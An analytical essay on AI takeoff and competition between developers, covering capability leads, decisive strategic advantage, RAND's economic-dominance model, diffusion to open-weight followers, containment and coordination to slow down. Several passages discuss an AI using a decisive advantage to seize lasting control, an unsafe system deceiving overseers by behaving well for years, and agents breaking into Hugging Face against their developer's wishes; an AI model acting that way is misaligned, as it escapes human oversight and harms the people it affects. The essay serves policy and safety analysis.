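A developer's lead can be measured in months or in capability, and one can shrink while the other grows. The lead in months is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present position, and it limits how long a careful leader can stop work without losing first place. The lead in capability is how much better the leader's systems are today, and it determines what the leader could do to its rivals.

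METR's measure of AI capability gives a rough way to convert a lead in time into a lead in capability. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach 27 hours. At that rate, a six-month lead makes the time horizon of the leader's model 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, times as long as the follower's. If the leader's horizon is 27 hours, the follower's is about eight and a half hours. If horizons doubled every month, the same lead would make the leader's horizon 64 times as long, and the follower's would be 25 minutes.

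The estimated doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. With a 10 per cent change either way, time horizons would still grow by a factor of about 2.9 to 3.6 in six months.

It is harder to know what a factor of 3.2 means in practice. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of METR's results with internal figures from OpenAI and Google.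 At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A developer with three times a rival's horizon on METR's tasks could therefore have a much smaller advantage in the work that would make it powerful.

Whether a lead in capability grows during a takeoff depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research doubles. Suppose a follower starts its takeoff six months after the leader, takes the same path and learns nothing from the leader. If the first doubling takes six months, the leader's software is twice as good as the follower's when the follower starts. The table shows the size of that advantage when the leader completes its tenth doubling.

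| *r* | Leader's advantage when the follower starts | Leader's advantage after its tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 108 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2 times | 1.04 times |

The lead is six months in every case. When *r* is 2, the follower has completed only about three doublings when the leader completes its tenth. Even this advantage may be temporary. If software has the same upper limit for everyone, the follower catches up six months after the leader reaches that limit. The leader would have to use its advantage in the meantime to gain something that lasts.

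### Bostrom's case for a decisive advantage

Bostrom thought one developer might well end up alone in front. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an earlier instalment of the reading group's notes on his book, summarises his argument. In some historical technology races, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A takeoff shorter than that gap could be over before the second project's takeoff began. If the takeoff were slower, the second project might begin its own before the first reached superintelligence but still be far behind at that point, as in the top row of the table. The leader could then have a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to dominate the rest of the world.

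Having that ability does not mean using it. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. One reader of the notes suggested that a government would refuse a gamble with equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed, but a less risk-averse AI might accept it. Bostrom also thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to take lasting control.

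In a guest contribution to the same notes, Christiano objected that new technologies usually spread, because a small group does research more slowly than the rest of the world and normally earns more by selling its technology than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. By the same reckoning, a company that spent $100 billion would need to become only about 100 times as productive.

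### Kokotajlo's argument from a gradual takeoff

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could win even without a sudden jump. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), he accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive advantage.

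Kokotajlo argued from military history. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years. A lead of that length should then be enough for conquest, and he thought such leads were fairly common in technology.

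Kokotajlo also argued that the leading project can widen its lead even if the rest of the world combined discovers far more. In his model, each project can use every published innovation as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most to work with, so it discovers new secrets slightly faster than any single rival and the gap grows.

To stay alone in front, the leader has to keep its secrets. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thought a company could do better because it has fewer people to watch and would need to keep quiet for only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the Americans to build a bomb. Kokotajlo also thought investors or a government could support a project that sold nothing, as DeepMind's parent company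 was then funding DeepMind at a loss of about a billion dollars a year. Companies already withhold ideas that could help their rivals, as Anthropic did when it redacted evidence from METR's assessment.

One of Kokotajlo's illustrations needs faster progress than he began with. In it, the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at the rate he began with, 10 to 100 times the old speed, six months equals 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast for six months to equal the 30 years his argument requires.

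### The flaw he found

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument for a more basic reason, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with one measured in time. When everyone's progress speeds up, the same set of secret ideas gives a developer a shorter lead in time.

Suppose the world discovers 100 important ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows. A rival would need three years to catch up. If the world's progress becomes ten times as fast, it discovers 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. Kokotajlo's argument requires a three-year lead at that speed, so the leader would need 3,000 ideas that nobody else knows, ten times as many as it had.

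He compared two developers to identical cars entering a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the time gap shrinks. The wind represents published research, which helps the follower as much as the leader.

How much this matters depends on the leader's share of all new ideas. If the leader discovers and hides 10 per cent of them, and its rivals know everything else, the world must produce 27,000 new ideas before the leader has the 2,700 extra secrets it needs, which would have taken 270 years at the old speed. If the leader's share is 30 per cent, it needs 90 years' worth of progress, close to the century of progress in a decade imagined in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Kokotajlo guessed that a company with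 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

In his revised view, a decisive advantage is therefore less likely the more widely progress is shared. He still thought it more likely than in past periods of rapid change, partly because he expected AI research to speed up more than spying. He and Christiano also disagreed less than it had seemed. Christiano agreed that a major country might get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo did not expect a company to fight the United States, but thought one might gain control of the American government through lobbying and activism made more effective by AI.

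### RAND's model of economic dominance

Kokotajlo's model leaves out what a leader earns by using its AI. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models two economic blocs to find when an early lead grows by itself. He defines a decisive economic advantage as one where AI, its use and investment reinforce one another so strongly that the follower cannot restore the balance soon enough to matter.

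Sytsma follows three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap, *T*, is the difference in the quality of their AI. The deployment gap, *D*, is the difference in how widely they use it, and the hardware gap, *H*, is the difference in the computing capacity available to run it. All three are logarithms, so doubling a gap turns a twofold advantage into a fourfold one. After any initial advantage has faded, and with simpler letters than Sytsma's, they change each year as follows:

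Ṫ = *aT* + β min(*D*, *H*)

Ḋ = *bD* + ρ*T* − τ max(*D* − *H*, 0)

Ḣ = *cH* + μ*Y*

The numbers *b* and *c* are negative because followers copy, buy and build what the leader has. The number *a* is negative if knowledge spreads faster than the leader adds to it, and positive if better AI helps the leader keep improving its AI faster than the follower can. The β term represents what developers learn from using AI at scale, and ρ accounts for people using better AI more. τ slows deployment when it outgrows the hardware. *Y* is the gap in income, and μ sets the rate at which the leader spends some of it on more hardware.

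If hardware is plentiful, the gaps close when *a* + *b* is negative and *ab* is greater than βρ. If *a* is positive, they always grow. For example, if *a* and *b* are both −0.2, each gap would halve every three and a half years on its own. With β and ρ both at 0.1, the gaps halve about every seven years. With both at 0.3, the gaps double about every seven years, so the leader pulls away even though its knowledge keeps spreading.

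A shortage of hardware slows the leader, but the follower may still fall further behind. The leader can spend its higher income on chips and data centres, use them to run more AI, learn from that use and earn still more. When investment responds quickly, this loop outweighs the forces that close the gap if βμ is greater than *a*(*c* + μ). If *a* and *c* are −0.2 and μ is 0.1, β must be above 0.2.

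Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random parameter values. The forces that close gaps prevailed in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and *a* was positive in 96 per cent of those runs. But Sytsma drew *a* evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, and that choice of range made it positive in about five-eighths of all runs. When *a* was not positive, only about one run in twenty reached a hundredfold gap. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about what follows from self-reinforcing AI research than about how likely it is.

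The gap closed in 20 to 24 per cent of runs, whether the leader's head start was three months or two years. A longer head start mainly made extreme outcomes more common. When investment responded quickly, the longer head start raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent. A developer's lead in months may therefore be a poor guide to whether it will stay in front.

Sytsma's model is less informative about a takeoff lasting months. Even with self-reinforcing research, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich. The model's blocs are whole economies, with far more resources than a company, and their AI is always reliable and under control. The model keeps the strength of each effect constant. Copying could plausibly become easier as the gap widened, because there would be more to copy, and Sytsma notes that runaway growth could then end at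 a very large but stable gap. Economic dominance also falls short of a decisive strategic advantage, since a country with a hundredth of the leader's income might still deter it with nuclear weapons.

### What could keep rivals close

Technological leaders have tended to lose their advantage as others caught up. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a short article that accompanies Sytsma's report, points out that Britain lost its monopoly on machinery and America its dominance in semiconductors. To avoid the same outcome, the leader in AI would have to overcome several pressures at once.

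Theft could quickly remove a large lead. If capability doubles every month, a follower six months behind has a 64th of the leader's capability. If it steals a model that is one month old, it has half. Bostrom apparently thought that even a project that could closely observe its rival's work would need months to change its approach, but a reader of the notes asked why it couldn't run the stolen code. The project could do so if it had enough suitable chips, though its staff might not know how to improve the code.

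A faster takeoff gives spies less time to steal the leader's newest model. If they succeed once a year on average, the chance of at least one theft is 95 per cent during a three-year takeoff but only 28 per cent during a four-month one. That rate might change, because AI could help the leader to catch spies or could help the spies.

Trade spreads technology more openly. A leading developer that refuses to sell anything gives up income, and in a rapidly growing economy its backers may soon be poor compared with the owners of rivals that do sell. The developer can avoid much of this dilemma by selling access to its model without handing over the weights, because customers get the benefit while the method stays secret. But rival developers may be among those customers and can use the model in their own research. A government could support a secret project for longer than private backers could,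 because it could tax the growing economy.

The leader also depends on suppliers that its rivals share, including chipmakers that all rely on ASML's machines. A supplier would normally rather have several customers than one, and its government can stop it from selling to any of them. The leader's dependence on suppliers protects followers less if the takeoff comes from better software on chips the leader already has.

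Physical bottlenecks make it hard to turn a lead in software into other kinds of power. Sytsma cites estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a semiconductor plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. A developer six months ahead could not finish either before its rival caught up in software, unless its AI made construction several times faster. Otherwise, it would need to gain a lasting advantage by faster means, such as hacking or political influence. Whether superhuman AI could gain such an advantage within months is perhaps the largest uncertainty in the case for a single winner.

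Rivals can add bottlenecks deliberately. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supplies once the leader is five times as rich. The strongest version prevented 93 per cent of the hundredfold gaps that would otherwise have occurred in runs without self-reinforcing AI research, but only 12 per cent in runs with it. States might go further and sabotage a project that seemed about to win. The leader's own government could also take over the project, as Bostrom expected large powers to consider. That would change who controlled the leading project but would not necessarily create more competitors.

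Together, these pressures make a permanent lead for one company unlikely in a takeoff that lasts years. They are much weaker if the takeoff ends within a few months, because spies, factories and governments may all be too slow. Measured gaps between leading and following models are only months long, so a takeoff would have to be about that fast to leave one developer alone in front.

### How the length of the lead changes the race argument

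If the lead lasts, the outcome depends on the first developer's controls. A careful developer could prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system, and Kokotajlo hoped it would help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. If the developer's controls were weak, nobody else would be strong enough to contain the damage.

If the lead is short, later developers' controls matter too. Suppose the leader has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of five followers has an independent 10 per cent chance if it builds the same kind of system. The total risk is 2 per cent if the leader keeps its lead and uses it to stop the followers, but 42 per cent if the lead is short and all five build the system. In the second case, halving the leader's risk would barely change the total, whereas halving each follower's would cut it to 24 per cent. However, containment could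 be easier when developers are nearly level.

A careful leader might plan to use some of its lead for safety work, but it gives up more of its capability advantage by doing so when progress is fast. If a developer with a six-month lead pauses for three months while its rival continues, its advantage falls from a factor of 3.2 to 1.8 when capability doubles every 3.6 months. If capability doubles monthly, the advantage falls from a factor of 64 to 8. The leader is still three months ahead in both cases. A leader that only wanted to stay in front could accept either loss, but one relying on overwhelming superiority to stop its rivals might not.

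Developers and governments must choose their controls before they know how long a lead will last. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, warn that expecting an overwhelming and lasting advantage could itself drive states into an all-out race. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report a small example from RAND's exercises, where participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

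## Whether the spread of capability multiplies the danger or contains it

When the leading developer is only slightly ahead, several others soon have whatever it built. This could make a catastrophe more likely, because more developers have the means to cause one, or less likely, because a dangerous system would face others of similar strength. Which effect is stronger depends on how capability spreads, how fast, and whether it is more useful for attack or defence.

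### How followers catch up

Capability spreads most openly through publication. About a year after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3, researchers at the Chinese company Huawei released one of similar size. Half a year later, roughly six developers had done so, including some in South Korea and Israel, according to AI Safety Fundamentals, a provider of courses on AI risk. Some researchers thought the Chinese models performed much worse than GPT-3 despite their similar size. A published paper provides only a method, so a developer copying it still needs chips, data and skilled staff.

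A developer can also release an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. This spares followers the whole cost of training.

In *distillation*, a follower puts many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. In July 2026, Anthropic complained that Chinese companies were using distillation without permission to close the gap quickly (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic was asking for tighter export controls at the time, so it had a reason to stress the problem.

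Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which expensive experiments failed. Thieves can take the model weights. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists returning researchers and espionage among the American sources of Chinese capability, along with distillation, smuggled computing power and the help that Chinese developers get from using American models.

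A copy of a model's weights may be enough to carry out an attack, but a takeoff may also require a large number of chips. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers. A thief with a thousandth of the company's chips could run only 20,000. Open release and theft therefore spread the power to misuse AI more widely than the power to automate AI research.

### How far behind they are

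On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index that combines many tests, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the first proprietary model to reach 337, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

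A gap of this kind is smallest on the day an open-weight model is released, then grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November. If the next advance takes six months to arrive, the gap will have grown to about eight months by then.

Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks general ability, and its *Open-weight models* includes a separate measure for hacking.

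| Tester and date | What it tested | Gap behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
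| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |

It is unclear whether followers are catching up with the leaders. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for models from most of 2025, so followers had gained ground in that area. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap in general ability had widened slightly since October 2025.

Public tests probably make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can train for them. On a well-known public test of software engineering, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 at 87. On a private CAISI test, the scores were 42 and 61. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts the gap at four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones.

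A single figure in months can also hide a missing skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The leading models exploited an average of 20 of them well enough to run code of their choosing. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, managed none. Yet it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10 per cent, an attacker with 20 attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A real network would be harder to attack, since the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

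All these comparisons leave out models that developers keep to themselves, so the real gap could be longer or shorter. Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind, closer than earlier Chinese models, but added that more progress now happens each month.

The gap also depends on what the leaders do. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that what matters for pacing is how far behind China would be if American companies slowed down. Suppose a follower is six months behind and gets half of its progress by copying. If the leader stopped improving, leaving nothing new to copy, the follower would need a year to catch up.

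American companies and officials began closing several of these routes in November 2026. A new rule restricted Chinese developers' use of data centres abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that this delayed GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects its major releases to come 12 or more months apart, instead of six, if it loses all its overseas computing. Even if each new model still started only two months behind, the gap would then grow to 14 months before the next release. But predictions of a lasting Chinese lag have a poor record. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) recounts that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates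 of a six-to-12-month lag until Kimi K3 beat the best American models on a test of web programming in July 2026.

### Every follower is another chance to fail

If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, each follower that reaches a dangerous level adds to the risk. Yudkowsky allowed two years for five others to catch up with the leader, but followers now seem to need only months. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American leaders and dozens of strong Chinese developers. Most of the Chinese developers are not at the frontier, but capability keeps spreading after the first followers catch up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year.

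AI Safety Fundamentals adds that people may learn to build a dangerous system well before anyone learns to build it safely. The risk then depends on how many developers are active during that gap and for how long. Suppose the gap lasts 12 months and each developer with a dangerous system has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any month.

| Case | Months of exposure, all developers added together | Chance of catastrophe |
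|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | 12 | 6% |
| Five followers arrive after four months | 52 | 23% |
| Five followers arrive after ten months | 22 | 10% |
| Five followers arrive after four months, but a safe method arrives after six | 16 | 8% |

Slowing the followers helps a great deal in this example, and finding the safe method sooner helps slightly more. The calculation assumes that every developer adopts the method as soon as it exists. A developer that didn't would keep adding to the danger.

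It also assumes that followers are as careful as the leader, and evidence on misuse suggests some are less careful. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software, and the model refused none of them. It answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than the American models did. Stronger refusals would have offered little protection, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. These results do not show whether Z.ai is careless in other ways, such as in how it oversees AI that works on its research.

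### Karnofsky's minefield

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky gave the best-known account of how careful developers might cope with careless ones, comparing the development of powerful AI to a race through a minefield. Each player wants to be ahead, but anyone who moves too fast can set off a mine big enough to endanger all of them. A careful player can't simply stop, because the careless ones would keep going.

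His main hope is that the careful developers and governments together are always strong enough to contain the careless ones. They could stop a careless developer from deploying a dangerous system, or stop the system from causing a catastrophe once it is deployed. They would have to advance fast enough to keep that strength, but slowly enough to avoid causing a catastrophe themselves.

In Karnofsky's account, the spread of capability can help if enough of it goes to careful players, even if no developer is far ahead. If safe AI systems have already found and fixed most security holes, a dangerous system of similar capability will have fewer to exploit. It will also find it harder to make money or win allies when it competes with safe systems that are equally good at both.

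Karnofsky thought ordinary commercial incentives would not produce enough of the necessary work, including testing for hidden dangers, protecting weights from governments and monitoring projects around the world. He found the situation worrying even if a safe system took only 10 per cent more effort to build than a dangerous one, because so many players might not make the extra effort.

### What containment requires

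Containment can require a sufficient lead, a way to detect dangerous systems, effective defences and the authority to act, but not every case requires all four. A software fix protects its users even if nobody knows who is attacking them, whereas shutting down a secret project requires finding it and having the authority to stop it.

A lead gives defenders time to prepare. UK AISI makes this point about hacking, where defenders can use the best closed models for some months before attackers have a similar model without safeguards. A gap of four to seven months is long enough to fix a browser, but perhaps not to replace a hospital's old equipment.

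Dangerous use is hardest to detect when a model's weights are already public. A company can monitor customers who use its model through its servers, and can ban the ones who misuse it. Once it has released the weights, people can run copies on private machines where the company can't monitor them. Very large training runs are easier to find because they need many chips, so governments have a better chance of noticing a possible takeoff than of noticing every dangerous use of an existing model.

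The evidence on defence against hacking is mixed. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that defenders have already coped with one large jump in hacking capability. For years, freely available tools have found software flaws on a scale that no human could match. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An open model that trailed the frontier was therefore useful against a leading company's agents.

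But defenders who find a flaw must also get the fix to users. Firefox's developers publish fixes before every user has received them, and an attacker can study a fix to work out what was wrong. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model six or seven months behind the leaders, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. A stronger defensive model would not have removed the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, although faster updates would. A critic quoted by The Next Web observes that a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

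Defence is harder in biology because an attacker would need only one success with a virus, while a vaccine needs factories, trials and millions of willing patients. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master skills that are hard to learn from text. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can screen their customers whichever AI model those customers used. This is a good reason to strengthen such checks now, but these obstacles would offer less protection if later AI systems could guide a novice through the practical steps or find a supplier that does not screen.

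Authority is the least technical of the four requirements and may be the hardest to meet. No one can recall an open-weight model. A government can close a company on its own territory, but it can't close a project run by another nuclear power without risking a war. Even where governments have authority, they may not use it. The Next Web reports that a new White House framework for reviewing models' hacking ability doesn't appear to cover open-source models so far.

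### Nine safe systems and one unsafe one

*AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems*, a blog post from July 2025, describes a hard case for Karnofsky's hope. Nine laboratories build safe systems with general human-level ability or better, and a tenth builds one with dangerous aims. The post gives two reasons to doubt that the nine safe systems would contain the tenth. People surrounded by safe systems may conclude that the safety problem is solved and stop looking. The tenth system may also be good enough at deception to behave well for years.

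The nine systems may fail to stop the tenth even though they outnumber it, because they have other work to do. Suppose all ten are equally strong, the tenth spends all its capacity on attack, and each of the nine spends a tenth of its capacity on defence. Together, the nine then spend only nine-tenths as much on defence as the tenth spends on attack. If blocking an attack takes three times as much effort as making one, they would have to spend a third of their capacity on defence. If it takes 20 times as much, even their full capacity would not be enough.

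The balance can also change with time. If the nine stopped improving while the tenth doubled in strength every month, the tenth would be stronger than all of them combined after a little over three months. This is why Karnofsky wants careful developers to keep up. The same arithmetic gives some support to his hope, since the nine careful developers would keep their advantage as long as they advanced as fast as the tenth.

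In the post's worst case, Russia, alarmed that the United States and China have safe systems, rushes to build its own from stolen technology and black-market chips. The system appears safe, so officials gradually hand over more of the government to it. Because Russia admits no inspectors, other countries might learn too late that the system is unsafe, and Russia's nuclear weapons might prevent them from acting. The nine would then have working defences and enough capacity, but would lack timely detection and the authority to intervene.

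### Whether AI will be a "normal" technology

The minefield analogy holds only if a mine can go off suddenly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to resemble electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Some people adopt the products early, and organisations and habits adapt only later. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a model's test scores don't show whether a product based on it is useful.

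Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are costly, because people worry about safety and regulators demand evidence. If they are right, a careless developer's system could do less damage on the day it was finished, because nobody would yet have put it in charge of a power grid or an army. Its faults could come to light in less important jobs first. A large lead in capability would also take years to become a decisive strategic advantage. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both of Narayanan and Kapoor's main claims, that people will be slow to use advanced AI once it exists and that AI progress is subject to strict speed limits.

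Economic data from 2026 fit the slow view fairly well. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepts this part of their case. American growth has been average, unemployment has been below 5 per cent, and employment and wages have risen even in some jobs that looked easy to automate. But these figures mostly describe the effects of existing models on the economy, so they are weaker evidence of how quickly people would adopt a much more capable system.

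Automated AI research is the main evidence on the other side. A developer that uses its own AI to improve AI does not have to persuade a hospital, wait for a regulator or retrain another organization's staff. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic suggests that adoption inside a leading company can be quick. Research is still limited by factors such as the time and chips that experiments need, but not by slow adoption in the rest of society.

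Attackers can use AI before the rest of society adopts it, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept. Their argument about misuse relies on the balance between attack and defence, and on making society more resilient, rather than on slow adoption. A system that acts against its developer's wishes can also harm organisations that haven't adopted it, as happened when agents broke into Hugging Face.

Slow adoption is therefore a strong objection to scenarios in which people must hand over power before a disaster can occur, including the Russian one, but a weak objection to a takeoff inside one company or to attacks over the internet. It may also hurt defenders, because a hospital that takes five years to adopt AI will be using old defences against new attacks.

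### When diffusion helps and when it harms

Whether the spread of capability increases or contains the danger depends first on what spreads. Karnofsky would share safety techniques widely and keep dangerous model weights secret. He would share demonstrations of powerful AI more selectively than safety techniques, because they might encourage careless developers. Gan's result in favour of immediate publication holds only if all developers are equally careful.

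Wide access helps most where defenders can act as fast as attackers and one repair protects many people, as with software that updates itself. It does the most harm where a single successful attack can't be undone, as with an engineered virus. It also matters whether defenders get access first. Suppose a power company needs three months to repair its systems with the help of a new model. The company is safe if attackers get a similar model after five months, but it is exposed for the full three months if the developer releases the weights on the first day.

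This makes restrictions more useful than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. They argue that governments should invest in resilience instead, because limits on access delay the spread of capability by only a few months and would require increasingly intrusive enforcement. They are right that a delay achieves little if nobody uses it. But a power company that has the money and staff to make repairs still needs the three months, so resilience makes each month of delay more valuable. Their warning against relying on restrictions alone is stronger, because a single discovery that made training much cheaper could end the delay and leave a society that had prepared nothing else badly exposed.

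The spread of capability would offer less protection in a fast takeoff, unless followers' delay shrank as progress sped up. A follower four months behind may be strong enough to help contain the leader today, but if capability doubled every month, it would have only a sixteenth of the leader's capability. The leader would be almost unopposed for the four months after it reached each dangerous threshold. The follower would then reach the same threshold, and if its controls were weak, its mistakes would add to the leader's.

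## Whether developers and states can agree to slow down

A slower takeoff would give careful developers and governments more time to contain a dangerous system, and safety researchers more time to find methods that work. Developers could agree to slow down together, but whether the agreement lasted would depend on what each developer would do if it were sure the others had stopped.

### What kind of game the race is

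Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between racing and holding back. In the tables below, the first number in each pair is what the outcome is worth to A, and the second is what it is worth to B. The race might be a *prisoner's dilemma*:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. More trust wouldn't help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back. An agreement would need a penalty large enough to make racing alone worth less than 3.

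In an *assurance game*, each side would rather stop than race as long as the other stops too. Katzke and Futerman, who call this a trust dilemma, use the following values for two states. (Their own table makes sense only if the second player's payoff comes first, so the order here is reversed.)

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

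It is still an equilibrium for both states to race, because a state that stops alone gets 0 instead of 1. But it is also an equilibrium for both to hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, A expects 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so holding back is better if *q* is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. The two states mainly need reliable information about each other and may not need penalties.

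A developer that thinks the danger is small may not want an agreement. Suppose such a developer, B, values racing alone at 4, both racing at 3, both holding back at 2 and holding back alone at 0. B would race whatever its rival A did, and would refuse even a perfectly enforced treaty, because it prefers both racing to both holding back. It would hold back only if someone changed its mind or forced it to stop.

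Real developers also choose more than once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time, and they may hold back without government intervention if the danger is great enough.

### Whether developers want to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that AI capability could soon outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

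The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge could change what developers do in an assurance game, where a developer that wants to stop will do so only if it believes its rivals want to stop too.

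Karnofsky had rejected this picture of the race a year earlier. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that too many people in AI either don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He expected that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would be delighted, because they would be more likely to win and could recruit more easily. Even if everyone who shared his concerns left the AI companies, he thought progress would slow only slightly. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, so he has a large financial stake in the view that a careful company should stay in the race.

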